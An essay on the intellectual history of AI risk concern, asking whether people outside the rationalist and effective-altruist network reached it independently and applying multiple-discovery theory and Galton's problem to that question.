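# Independent Arrivals at AI Risk Concern outside the Rationalist and Effective-Altruist Network

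## The network and the claim that AI risk concern began with it

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced or autonomous AI could do grave harm because people fail to control it. Many histories of that belief begin with a small group that met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Its members set up a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 and a website, LessWrong, in 2009. They later attracted attention and funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good through evidence and calculation. These people and organizations make up the network, though its boundary depends on whether one counts only staff and donors or also everyone who once spoke at its conferences.

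People outside the network, including a Silicon Valley engineer, several philosophers and a co-author of a standard AI textbook, voiced the same fear. Some may have arrived at it independently, meaning they did not get it from the network directly or through somebody else. Others may have picked it up secondhand without realizing it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do most of the mental work a person can do, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than people at almost all of it. AGI would supposedly lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself mental work, so a machine that surpassed people at all mental work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far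 behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso is close to what researchers now call alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

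### From a mailing list to a funded movement

The oldest part of the network is the Extropian movement, a libertarian circle of transhumanists, who think humanity should use technology to outgrow its physical and mental limits. Globaia dates the movement's Extropy Institute to 1988. The Extropians mailing list opened in 1991, where people argued about cryonics, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and AI. Nick Bostrom, later a philosopher at Oxford, joined in 1995. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also took part, and the investor Peter Thiel did at times.

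In 1996, at 17, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". The singularity is the point past which machines smarter than people make the future unpredictable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had popularized the term in a 1993 essay that raised the possibility of the "physical extinction of the human race". Yudkowsky traced his vocation to a single page of Vinge's. Anybody could buy Vinge's books, so an outsider who sounds like Yudkowsky may have been influenced by Vinge instead.

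In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, Yudkowsky talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organization. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In its first years, the institute did little more than support Yudkowsky's own research. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

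In 2003 Bostrom published the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Two years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject a base at a university. He also advised the Singularity Institute, so the two organizations were connected from the start. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in February 2006, and that year it launched the Singularity Summit with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The yearly conference gave the tiny nonprofit access to technologists and wealthy people.

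Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006 with sponsorship from Bostrom's institute, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in February 2009 as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". He thought humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligence, so he wanted a community of people trained to catch their own errors in advance.

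Effective altruism began with global poverty and came to AI late. Its central body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, dates from 2011. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, published a critical assessment titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In it, he reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered in clear writing.

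Ties still grew from 2013. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and the next year granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The OpenAI grant was 300 times Thiel's 2006 gift. People who were already warning about AI in 2000 or 2005 can hardly have done so for this money.

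### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The Singularity Institute began as an effort to build advanced AI rather than to warn about it, and its founder wanted to build it soon. In its tax filings, the institute stated that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It used "Friendly" to describe advanced AI designed to remain benevolent.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, described how that changed. As a young man he had accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he thought that if humanity survived, the Singularity would certainly come and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". By 2001 he saw friendliness as a problem that someone had to solve, and in June of that year he released a long work on it, *Creating Friendly AI*. He still thought that going forward at full speed was the wisest choice. He changed his mind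 in "late 2002", when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realized what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He decided he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build such a system safely.

The problem was on paper within a year of the institute's founding, but Yudkowsky took more than two years to become fully alarmed. He wrote this account six years after the event, and it reads like a conversion story, so it is better to rely on dated documents where they exist. They mostly agree with his account. Burden et al. find that in *Creating Friendly AI* Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to hold "nearly absolute physical power over our world" but thought it controllable if its makers got friendliness right. They could not establish when the institute as a whole stopped trying to hasten advanced AI. The purpose in its tax filings stayed the same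 through 2006, so at least on paper the institute changed its position some years after Yudkowsky did.

These dates limit the network's possible influence. Someone who published a warning in the spring of 2000 cannot have gotten the concern from an institute that did not yet exist or a founder who was not yet worried. The Extropians or Vinge remain possible sources.

### Four claims in one

A single-origin account is a history in which one person or group gets the credit or blame for creating AI risk concern. The claim that the concern began with them can mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence.

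1. *First to worry.* Nobody outside the network had the fear earlier. One dated warning from elsewhere refutes this.
2. *First to formulate.* The network turned a vague unease into a stated problem, with definitions and arguments that other people could work on. An earlier warning leaves this claim standing, but an earlier analysis of comparable depth would not.
3. *First to organize.* The network created the first bodies with staff, donors and a program of work devoted to the danger.
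4. *Cause of other people's worry.* Whoever had the fear first, the people who have it now got it from the network.

The network was not the first to worry about AI risk, if "first to worry" means first of anyone, because Good wrote his proviso about a docile machine 35 years before the Singularity Institute opened. The claim that the network formulated the problem is stronger, and Yudkowsky made a version of it himself. As late as January 2006 he wrote that, as far as he could discern, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the topic. He must have meant that nobody had worked the problem through, not that nobody had raised it, because he credits Good on his own website with the term "intelligence explosion".

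The claim about cause is the hardest to test because it has to be checked person by person. Knowing who wrote first or who was most famous is not enough, since a later writer may have persuaded thousands of people while an earlier one may have had no readers.

### Who gives the single-origin accounts

The most quoted tribute comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". These claims are all about building AGI, and Altman did not write that Yudkowsky was the first to fear it or that anyone at OpenAI got that fear from him.

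Altman's tone is also uncertain. He added that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize", and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a news story reposted on a blog, raises the possibility that he was trolling Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI is a disaster. Altman is a first-hand witness to OpenAI's founding, but he was describing another company when he discussed DeepMind's funding.

Journalists have told much the same story with more emphasis on the money. Keach Hagey published a biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, in May 2025, and *Wired* headlined its extract "How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution". Read literally, the headline is again a claim about who prompted the development of AI, rather than who first worried about its risks. Alton's *The end is nigh*, in *The Spectator*, comes closer to addressing that worry. It calls Yudkowsky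 a key thinker behind effective altruism and "one of the first" to take superintelligent AI seriously, which leaves open that others did so equally early.

Academic histories tend to credit the network with formulating the concern about AI risk. Burden et al. treat most thought on the subject before 2000, including Good's and Vinge's, as "extremely speculative", and see a shift in the 2000s to more rigorous reasoning with the tools of decision theory. They chiefly discuss Yudkowsky and Bostrom for that decade. They do not claim that either was the first to worry, and their chapter opens with much older fears.

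*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that the whole AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces alignment research to the same two men, but it also traces AI safety to the ethics of technology and to safety engineering, the older study of why plants and aircraft fail. The conclusions of such histories depend partly on which communities they cover. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues follow the ideas that drew several communities together under effective altruism and AI safety, and they state that they will not explore parallel communities in depth. That is a reasonable way to study a community, but it cannot show that the parallel ones got their ideas from it.

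The hostile version of the claim comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement. They call its beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and re-engineering it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their 2024 paper by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the framework behind much of the drive for AGI to Anglo-American eugenics and argues that those who pursue AGI use "the language of 'safety'" to escape accountability. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and says the race to build AGI emerged from it.

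This genealogy treats the fear of AGI as an offshoot of the ambition to build it. At a public event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres argued that the "doomers", Yudkowsky above all, look forward to the same future of digital minds and space colonization as those who want to accelerate AI, and that the two groups differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on this argument to explain the roots of the AI safety movement as a whole, a broader use than in DAIR's summary, which is about the pursuit of AGI.

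Much of the evidence for the genealogy is solid. Bostrom was an Extropian and a founder of organized transhumanism, and his institute shared offices with effective altruists. These ties help show who organized the concern and, to a degree, who formulated it, but they leave open whether someone without them could reach the same fear. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes the seven items as a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and doubts that the label explains much. That looseness is a problem here because if the bundle includes any technologist who speculates about superhuman machines, no case could count as independent, and the single-origin account would be true by definition.

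### The people outside

MIRI itself has allowed for an exception. In a 2013 blog post quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, it wrote that the analysis of AGI in the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* "appears to be intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition".

Several better-known cases are harder to judge. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* in April 2000 for people to give up developing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in hardware, predicted a war over whether to create godlike machines. Machine ethicists, academics who study how to build machines that follow ethical principles, held a founding symposium in 2005. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, many of them roboticists, lawyers and disarmament workers, fear machines that choose and attack targets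 without a human decision. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, warns of systems that effectively pursue badly specified objectives. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010, are the closest of these figures to the network. Altman and Alton both say Yudkowsky helped the company get its early funding.

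## Who counts as inside the network

Whether someone became concerned about AI risk independently of the network depends on who counts as a member and when that person joined. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a record of the conference's talks, lists Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind as 2010 speakers. They count as insiders if the network includes speakers, but not if it includes only staff and donors. Under either definition, their 2010 talks are not evidence of what they believed in 2005.

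### Three boundaries

The narrow boundary includes staff, funders and people who describe themselves as members, identified from payrolls, donor lists and their own words. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, names donors of $5,000 or more who agreed to be listed. Open Philanthropy has given $15.9 million, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn $1.63 million, and Peter Thiel's foundation almost exactly the same amount as Tallinn. Few people would dispute that such donors belong to the network. But the list gives totals without dates, so it doesn't show when any of them joined.

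The middle boundary adds Summit speakers, grantees and regular correspondents. Speakers did not necessarily agree with the Summit's organizers. The environmentalist Bill McKibben spoke in 2006, the science journalist John Horgan debated Ray Kurzweil in 2008, and the psychologist Steven Pinker talked about the history of violence in 2012. In *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of these organizations, Joshua Fox (2013) thought that famous speakers vouched for the institute's seriousness "if not its views". One supporter commented that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who "didn't really agree with us".

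Correspondents could be just as doubtful. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell questioned Tallinn about the Singularity Institute in a phone call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up together. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the idea of "friendly AI" was so vague that it most likely would not apply at all to what actually happened. The middle boundary includes people who were exposed to the arguments, whether or not they agreed. Their exposure is still worth knowing about, because a person who rejects an argument in 2011 may come back to it years later.

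The wide boundary adds the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, chiefly the Extropians mailing list, the Foresight Institute and the World Transhumanist Association. The mailing list is the main record of these circles. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages, so anybody can check whether a given person posted and when. But a name in the archive is weak evidence of membership. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* says the list and the Extropians' conferences also attracted people who liked futuristic ideas but were "not necessarily joiners".

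Each boundary includes everyone inside the one before it. The table gives the earliest date at which three hard cases fall inside each.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2006, if his institute's sponsorship of a blog makes him a funder | 2001 at the earliest, as a correspondent | Mid-1990s |
| Ray Kurzweil | Never, except on paper | 2006, as a Summit partner and speaker | 2006 at the latest |
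| Jaan Tallinn | About 2009, as a donor | About 2009 | About 2009 |

### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom was a transhumanist long before effective altruism existed. By October 1997 he was arguing on the Extropians list about what its members should call themselves. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997), he explained that extropianism included a political belief in "something like anarcho-capitalism", so every extropian was a transhumanist, but not the reverse. In another message in the thread, he asked for a general term for people who think "like us". In February 1998, he used *Announcement* (1998) to tell the list about the new World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with the philosopher David Pearce to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline.

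Bostrom later made the connection sound weaker. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), he apologized for a racist message he had sent to the list 26 years earlier and wrote that he had "occasionally posted" there as a student. By then he had an obvious reason to distance himself from the list. His posts from 1997 and 1998 are better evidence of the connection, and he wrote them while he was trying to organize the movement.

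Bostrom was never an outsider under the wide boundary, but he began as one under the other two, because his 1998 paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive came out two years before the Singularity Institute opened. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which he first presented in April 2001, shows contact with the institute. In it he thanked Brian Atkins, one of the institute's founders, for comments. In one of its scenarios, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI for further analysis.

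Bostrom ranked that scenario fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, below the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulated universe. Even so, he was warning of extinction by badly programmed AI more than a year before Yudkowsky says he became fully alarmed. Bostrom was already reading Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky may have been reading him, so after 2001 neither man's views can be treated as clearly independent of the other's.

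His ties to the Singularity Institute became formal later. He spoke on AI and existential risk at its first Summit in 2006, the year his Oxford institute began sponsoring the blog where Yudkowsky wrote. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article from that time, lists him as an adviser.

### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil had his own readers before the network existed. According to his biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* won a prize as the best computer science book of 1990, the year before the Extropians list opened. His 1999 bestseller, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, came out in nine languages. The biography is promotional, but the books' dates are not in dispute. Bostrom cited the 1999 book in *Existential Risks*, so Kurzweil's ideas were reaching transhumanist circles whether or not he belonged to them. He eventually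 joined the Foresight Institute's board of advisors, though the institute's notice, *Kurzweil, Gilmore join Foresight Board of Advisors*, is undated.

Kurzweil was also, on paper, a director of the Singularity Institute. Fox gave the dates of his term as 2007 to 2010, which he took from Wikipedia. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute when Fox was writing, replied that the minutes of board meetings pointed to a mix-up, and that for most of that period Kurzweil "didn't know he was on the Board". Muehlhauser had not been there himself. But if Muehlhauser was right, Kurzweil's seat on the board is no reason to put him inside the narrow boundary.

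His role in the Summit is better established. MIRI says it founded the conference with Kurzweil and Thiel. Tyler Emerson, whom Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists as the institute's executive director from 2004 to 2009, described the first Summit differently at the time. He called it "a Stanford event" in a note printed in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, saying that a university program had organized it and that the institute, Kurzweil's website and a transhumanist association at Stanford had co-sponsored it. In both accounts, Kurzweil was a partner with his own following. In 2009, the host introduced him as the reason everybody was there, and the reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought there was some truth in that.

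Kurzweil is inside the middle boundary from 2006, but that does not put his earlier readers inside it. Somebody who took an idea from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 got it from a common source, an earlier influence that reached both the network and the outsider. Fox found that Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean accelerating change in general, while Yudkowsky used it to mean the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil also expected technological change to go well on the whole, so a reader could finish his books expecting superhuman machines without fearing them.

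### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn got the concern from Yudkowsky and has never suggested otherwise. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018) describes how he came across "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007, two years after eBay bought Skype. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than a thousand articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them on his phone. He then emailed Yudkowsky, met him for four hours in California, and gave the institute $5,000.

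In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, an interview at an effective altruism conference, Tallinn said the argument that had persuaded him most was I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which he had met in Yudkowsky's version on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He therefore did not arrive at his concern independently of the network, as he might have if he had found Good's work in a library. He had told Karnofsky much the same in 2011, when he called the institute "the first group to bring this problem to my attention".

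Tallinn then became a source for other people. By 2018 he was funding 11 organizations, including the Cambridge risk center he had helped found. According to Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, he was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for a single round of grants funded by him.

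The middle boundary counts grantees as insiders, so it expands with every round of grants and is hard to use without dates. A researcher who had feared AI since the 1980s would become an insider on the day Tallinn's money arrived, although the money could not have caused the fear. A grant or a talk is relevant to the origin of someone's concern only if it came before the concern.

### Reading later alliances into earlier years

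Histories that start from today's alliances are prone to reading them into earlier contacts, above all with effective altruism, which did not exist as a movement in 2000. Among the people Bostrom thanked in *Existential Risks* is Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing on poverty later inspired effective altruists. The acknowledgement reflects a conversation between two philosophers in 2001, not an early interest in AI on the movement's part.

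The effective altruism movement and the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, were slow to come together even after 2011. Karnofsky published his criticism of the institute in 2012. In February 2013 a commenter on Fox's history named GiveWell and the career advisers 80,000 Hours as the institute's closest kin "outside the existential risk world", so he still saw them as separate from that world. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, has since given MIRI nearly ten times as much as Tallinn has. Judging membership by the donor list would therefore place Karnofsky and his colleagues in the network during years when they were still outside it and arguing with it.

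### The case for the wide boundary

There is still a good argument for defining the network broadly, because people in these circles talked much more than they published. Bostrom recalls that many first encountered transhumanist views on the Extropians list, and that its best conversations were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. Someone could read the list for years without posting and leave no trace. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's work for most of a year before emailing him. If he had never sent that email, historians might now list him as an independent case.

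People in these circles also met. Bostrom presented *Existential Risks* (2001) at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto and posted it to the Extropians list the next month. His acknowledgments include Robin Hanson, an Extropian regular, and Atkins of the Singularity Institute. He also thanks Bill Joy and Mark Gubrud, a physicist who later campaigned against autonomous weapons, who are both usually considered outsiders. The political scientist Henry Farrell goes further in The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023). He traces both those who celebrate AI and those who dread it to Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, and calls the two camps "accidental by-products of science fiction".

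I think the acknowledgments are weaker evidence than they look.

Joy's essay came out in April 2000, a year before Bostrom presented his paper, and Bostrom cited it, so the recorded influence runs from Joy to Bostrom. Joy may have talked to people in these circles before he wrote the essay, but acknowledgments from 2002 can't establish that.

Not everyone in these circles feared AI. The principles of extropianism included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and Yudkowsky himself spent the late 1990s hoping to bring superintelligence about sooner. A person could read the Extropians' mailing list every day and pick up the idea of superintelligence without the worry. Some people, including Vinge, did express the worry, but Vinge's essay was also available to people who had never heard of the Extropians.

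Farrell's lineage doesn't work as a boundary, though it may be sound as a history of ideas. If reading Vinge is enough to put someone inside the network, then reading the science fiction Vinge drew on should be enough too, and that would include nearly everyone who has thought about intelligent machines. The single-origin account would then be true by definition, as it is under the loosest reading of TESCREAL. The wide boundary is useful if it includes only groups that had lists, meetings and members. It then covers someone who posted to the Extropians list or attended a Foresight gathering before first warning about AI, but not someone who had only read Vinge.

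### A cut-off at 2014

Wherever the network's boundary is drawn, nobody can rule out exposure to its ideas for people who became concerned after a certain date. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. He was already giving public lectures and many press interviews in the years before that, according to *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research. Elon Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers within weeks of its publication, and newspapers around the world were soon covering its argument. From then on, almost anyone who began to worry about advanced AI had already met the network's ideas, even if only in a headline.

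Some people who became concerned after the cut-off may well have done so independently, but there is no way to check. Geoffrey Hinton's public warning of 2023 and the November 2026 essay on the danger of an intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, therefore cannot serve as tests of independence. The cut-off applies to when people began to worry, so someone who published a warning in 1999 is still a usable case, even if they have often quoted Bostrom since.

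## Theory: what multiple discovery shows and how to test for independence

If someone published their fears about uncontrollable AI in 1999 without having read or heard anything from the network, AI risk concern would be a case of multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same idea without learning it from each other. Sociologists and psychologists have studied such cases in science for about a century. Their work gives a rough idea of how often people reach an idea independently, and it includes many people who looked independent but were not.

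### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a paper listing 148 inventions that several people had made separately at about the same time. They found the cases in scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, reports their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know it in advance, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

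The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples", and discoveries made by only one person "singletons". In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons are the cases that need explaining, although most people assume they are the norm. The chemist Henry Cavendish, for example, died leaving many discoveries that nobody else knew about. Other people later made the same discoveries, so they can't have depended on his particular mind.

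Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that multiple discovery happens when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned to the problem. He pointed out that the theory was itself an example, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among many others, had noticed multiple discovery and drawn much the same conclusion.

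Merton was careful about the word "inevitable". Historians know who succeeded, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't say how many people have to try before somebody is likely to succeed.

By 2000 anyone could read Good's 1965 paper, Vinge's essay or Kurzweil's books, and computers were visibly improving. On Merton's view, it would be surprising if only one small circle had concluded from this that AI might be dangerous. That is a reason to look for independent cases, but it can't show that any particular person reached the concern independently.

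### Simonton's chance model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton thinks luck explains multiple discoveries better than necessity does. If the times made a discovery inevitable, many people should make it, so discoveries with four or five independent discoverers should be more common than those with two. But in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, Simonton (2018) reports that discoveries with two discoverers outnumber those with three or more combined, and that discoveries with only one outnumber all multiple discoveries.

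This is roughly the pattern of a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many chances to happen. A classic example is the number of Prussian cavalry soldiers killed by horse kicks in a year. If ideas of some kind have *m* independent discoverers on average, the probability that one of them has exactly *k* is

P(k) = e^(-m) m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. The table gives the results for averages of one and two discoverers.

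| Independent discoverers | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| One | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 8.0% | 32.3% |
| Multiples, as a share of ideas with any discoverer | 42% | 69% |

The last row leaves out ideas that nobody found, because historians can't see them. With m = 1, 63.2% of ideas have at least one discoverer and 26.4% have two or more, so about 42% of discovered ideas (26.4 / 63.2) have more than one discoverer. With m = 2, the same calculation gives 59.4 / 86.5, or about 69%.

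Both of Simonton's observations fit an average of *m* = 1. Neither would hold at *m* = 2, where singletons would make up only 31% of known ideas and groups of three or more would outnumber pairs. Singletons stop being the majority once *m* passes about 1.26.

Simonton summarizes the supporting studies in *Abstracts 1-199*. A 1978 paper found that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The next year he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, individual genius, and the zeitgeist, meaning the state of knowledge and interests at the time. Chance did best, and the zeitgeist came second. He then combined them in a single model, which seems right, because an idea whose ingredients are widely available will have a higher average, *m*, than one that needs rare equipment,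 while chance determines who discovers it.

Merton's side has a good reply about the singletons, which is that some were nearly multiples. A researcher who is about to submit a paper and finds that someone else has just published the result will often drop it, so history records only one discoverer. Merton says that an American information exchange in the 1950s was meant partly to spare scientists this experience. Simonton accepts part of the point, writing in 1978 that the observed number of multiples may be a serious underestimate. The true average could therefore be higher than one. It probably also varies with an idea's importance, since Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds independent discovery fairly common among ideas known to be big and less common among the rest.

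On either estimate, independent arrival is common, so it isn't extraordinary to claim that AI risk concern had more than one origin. Claiming a single origin isn't extraordinary either, because even with m = 2 nearly a third of known ideas have a single discoverer. The model describes large collections of ideas, so it can't be used to decide an individual case such as Bill Joy's.

Research on multiple discovery helps explain why the chance of independent arrival runs out. Simonton reports that the average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the 16th century to about two in the 20th. He suggests that faster publication caused this, because people can no longer make a discovery independently once they have heard of it. The 2014 cut-off for AI risk concern is based on the same reasoning.

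### Different ideas under one name

Simonton also objects that many listed multiples are not the same idea, and this objection matters more for AI. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, but Newton's version was so awkward that it held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century. The various steam turbines differed so much in design that Simonton thinks it is meaningless to call them one invention. Historians often group such work together long afterwards, when the details are less clear.

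Merton's evidence suggests that the discoverers themselves often disagreed with this. He and his colleague Elinor Barber closely examined 264 multiples. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% led to a serious fight over who was first, and people don't usually fight over priority unless they think they have had the same idea. The share fell to 33% for the first half of the 20th century. Merton thought scientists might have learned to expect duplication, but the more recent cases may also have been looser matches, as Simonton would predict.

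"AI risk concern" is a broad label of this kind. It covers the war Hugo de Garis predicted, weapons that pick their own targets, and Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Multiple discovery is almost guaranteed if the shared idea is only that machines might escape human control, but hardly anybody else will qualify if it has to be Bostrom's argument in detail.

It would be silly to count Ogburn as an early AI safety thinker, but stretching the label further would include him, because he too was concerned about technology running ahead of people. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) describes how he went on to build a theory of innovation on what he called cultural lags, the delays between a new technology and society's adjustment to it.

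The more detailed a match between two sources is, the stronger the evidence that one borrowed from the other. Many people will come up with a vague fear of powerful machines by themselves, but few will come up with the same five-step argument and the same odd example. Teachers also suspect copying more when two students make the same strange mistake than when they give the same right answer.

### Why copied agreement counts for less

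In 1888 Edward Tylor gave a talk in London comparing the marriage customs of some 350 peoples, and based his argument on how often certain customs occurred together. Francis Galton, who was chairing, asked how many of these cases were independent. Neighboring peoples might have taken a custom from a common source, in which case Tylor would be counting copies of one original. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. In 1975 Simonton described a method with a formula for the effective number of "nonredundant cases", which can be much smaller than the number of societies in the sample.

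The same correction applies to warnings about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that advanced AI will do grave harm because people fail to control it. Five experts then issue warnings. Each warning is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so each one doubles the odds.

If the five experts' warnings are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32. Odds of 1 to 9 become 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%. If four of the experts repeat the first, the odds only double, to 2 to 9, or about 18%. An observer who didn't know whether four had copied the first would see the same five warnings in either case.

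This can happen even if the experts don't copy each other. Three of them could all have taken the idea from Vinge without ever meeting. If the other two each worked it out independently, there are three separate sources, and the odds go up by a factor of eight.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers what a layperson should make of experts who agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right, however many of them there are.

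Goldman thought that an expert who is not completely independent still counts if the expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, perhaps because the expert would have caught some of the possible mistakes. In the example above, suppose the four later experts got the idea from the first but checked it a little, so that each multiplies the odds by 1.2. The total factor is then 2 × 1.2⁴, or about 4.

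If an expert such as Stuart Russell got the concern from Bostrom and then examined it with a lifetime's knowledge of AI, his agreement would still be some evidence that the danger is real, but not that the concern had a second origin.

### Several origins or a correct worry

Whether AI risk concern had several origins is a historical question, separate from whether the concern is correct, which depends on facts about machines. People on both sides confuse the two questions. Critics may dismiss the concern because they trace it to a small and odd group, while supporters may treat a long list of people who reached it independently as proof that the danger is real.

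The number of times an idea arises independently is not a safe guide to whether it is true. Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them 35 years later. Until then his theory had only one origin, but it was right. Merton thought that multiple discovery helps confirm a finding but warned that people have sometimes arrived independently at errors. People in many parts of the world independently concluded that the Sun goes round the Earth, because that is how it looks from the ground. Old stories about artificial servants that rebel could likewise lead engineers who have never met to fear the same thing.

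The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, whom Merton quotes, wrote that a voice heard by two people at once "appears to be more real and external". Independent agreement is persuasive for the same reason, but people who agree independently may still share the same source of error.

The multiple-discovery model also fits worries less well than scientific findings. After John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted an eighth planet, astronomers could look for Neptune with a telescope and see it. Nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence that way before a superintelligence exists. Worry also comes in degrees, so it is often unclear when someone first had it. Yudkowsky, for example, changed his mind slowly between 2000 and 2002.

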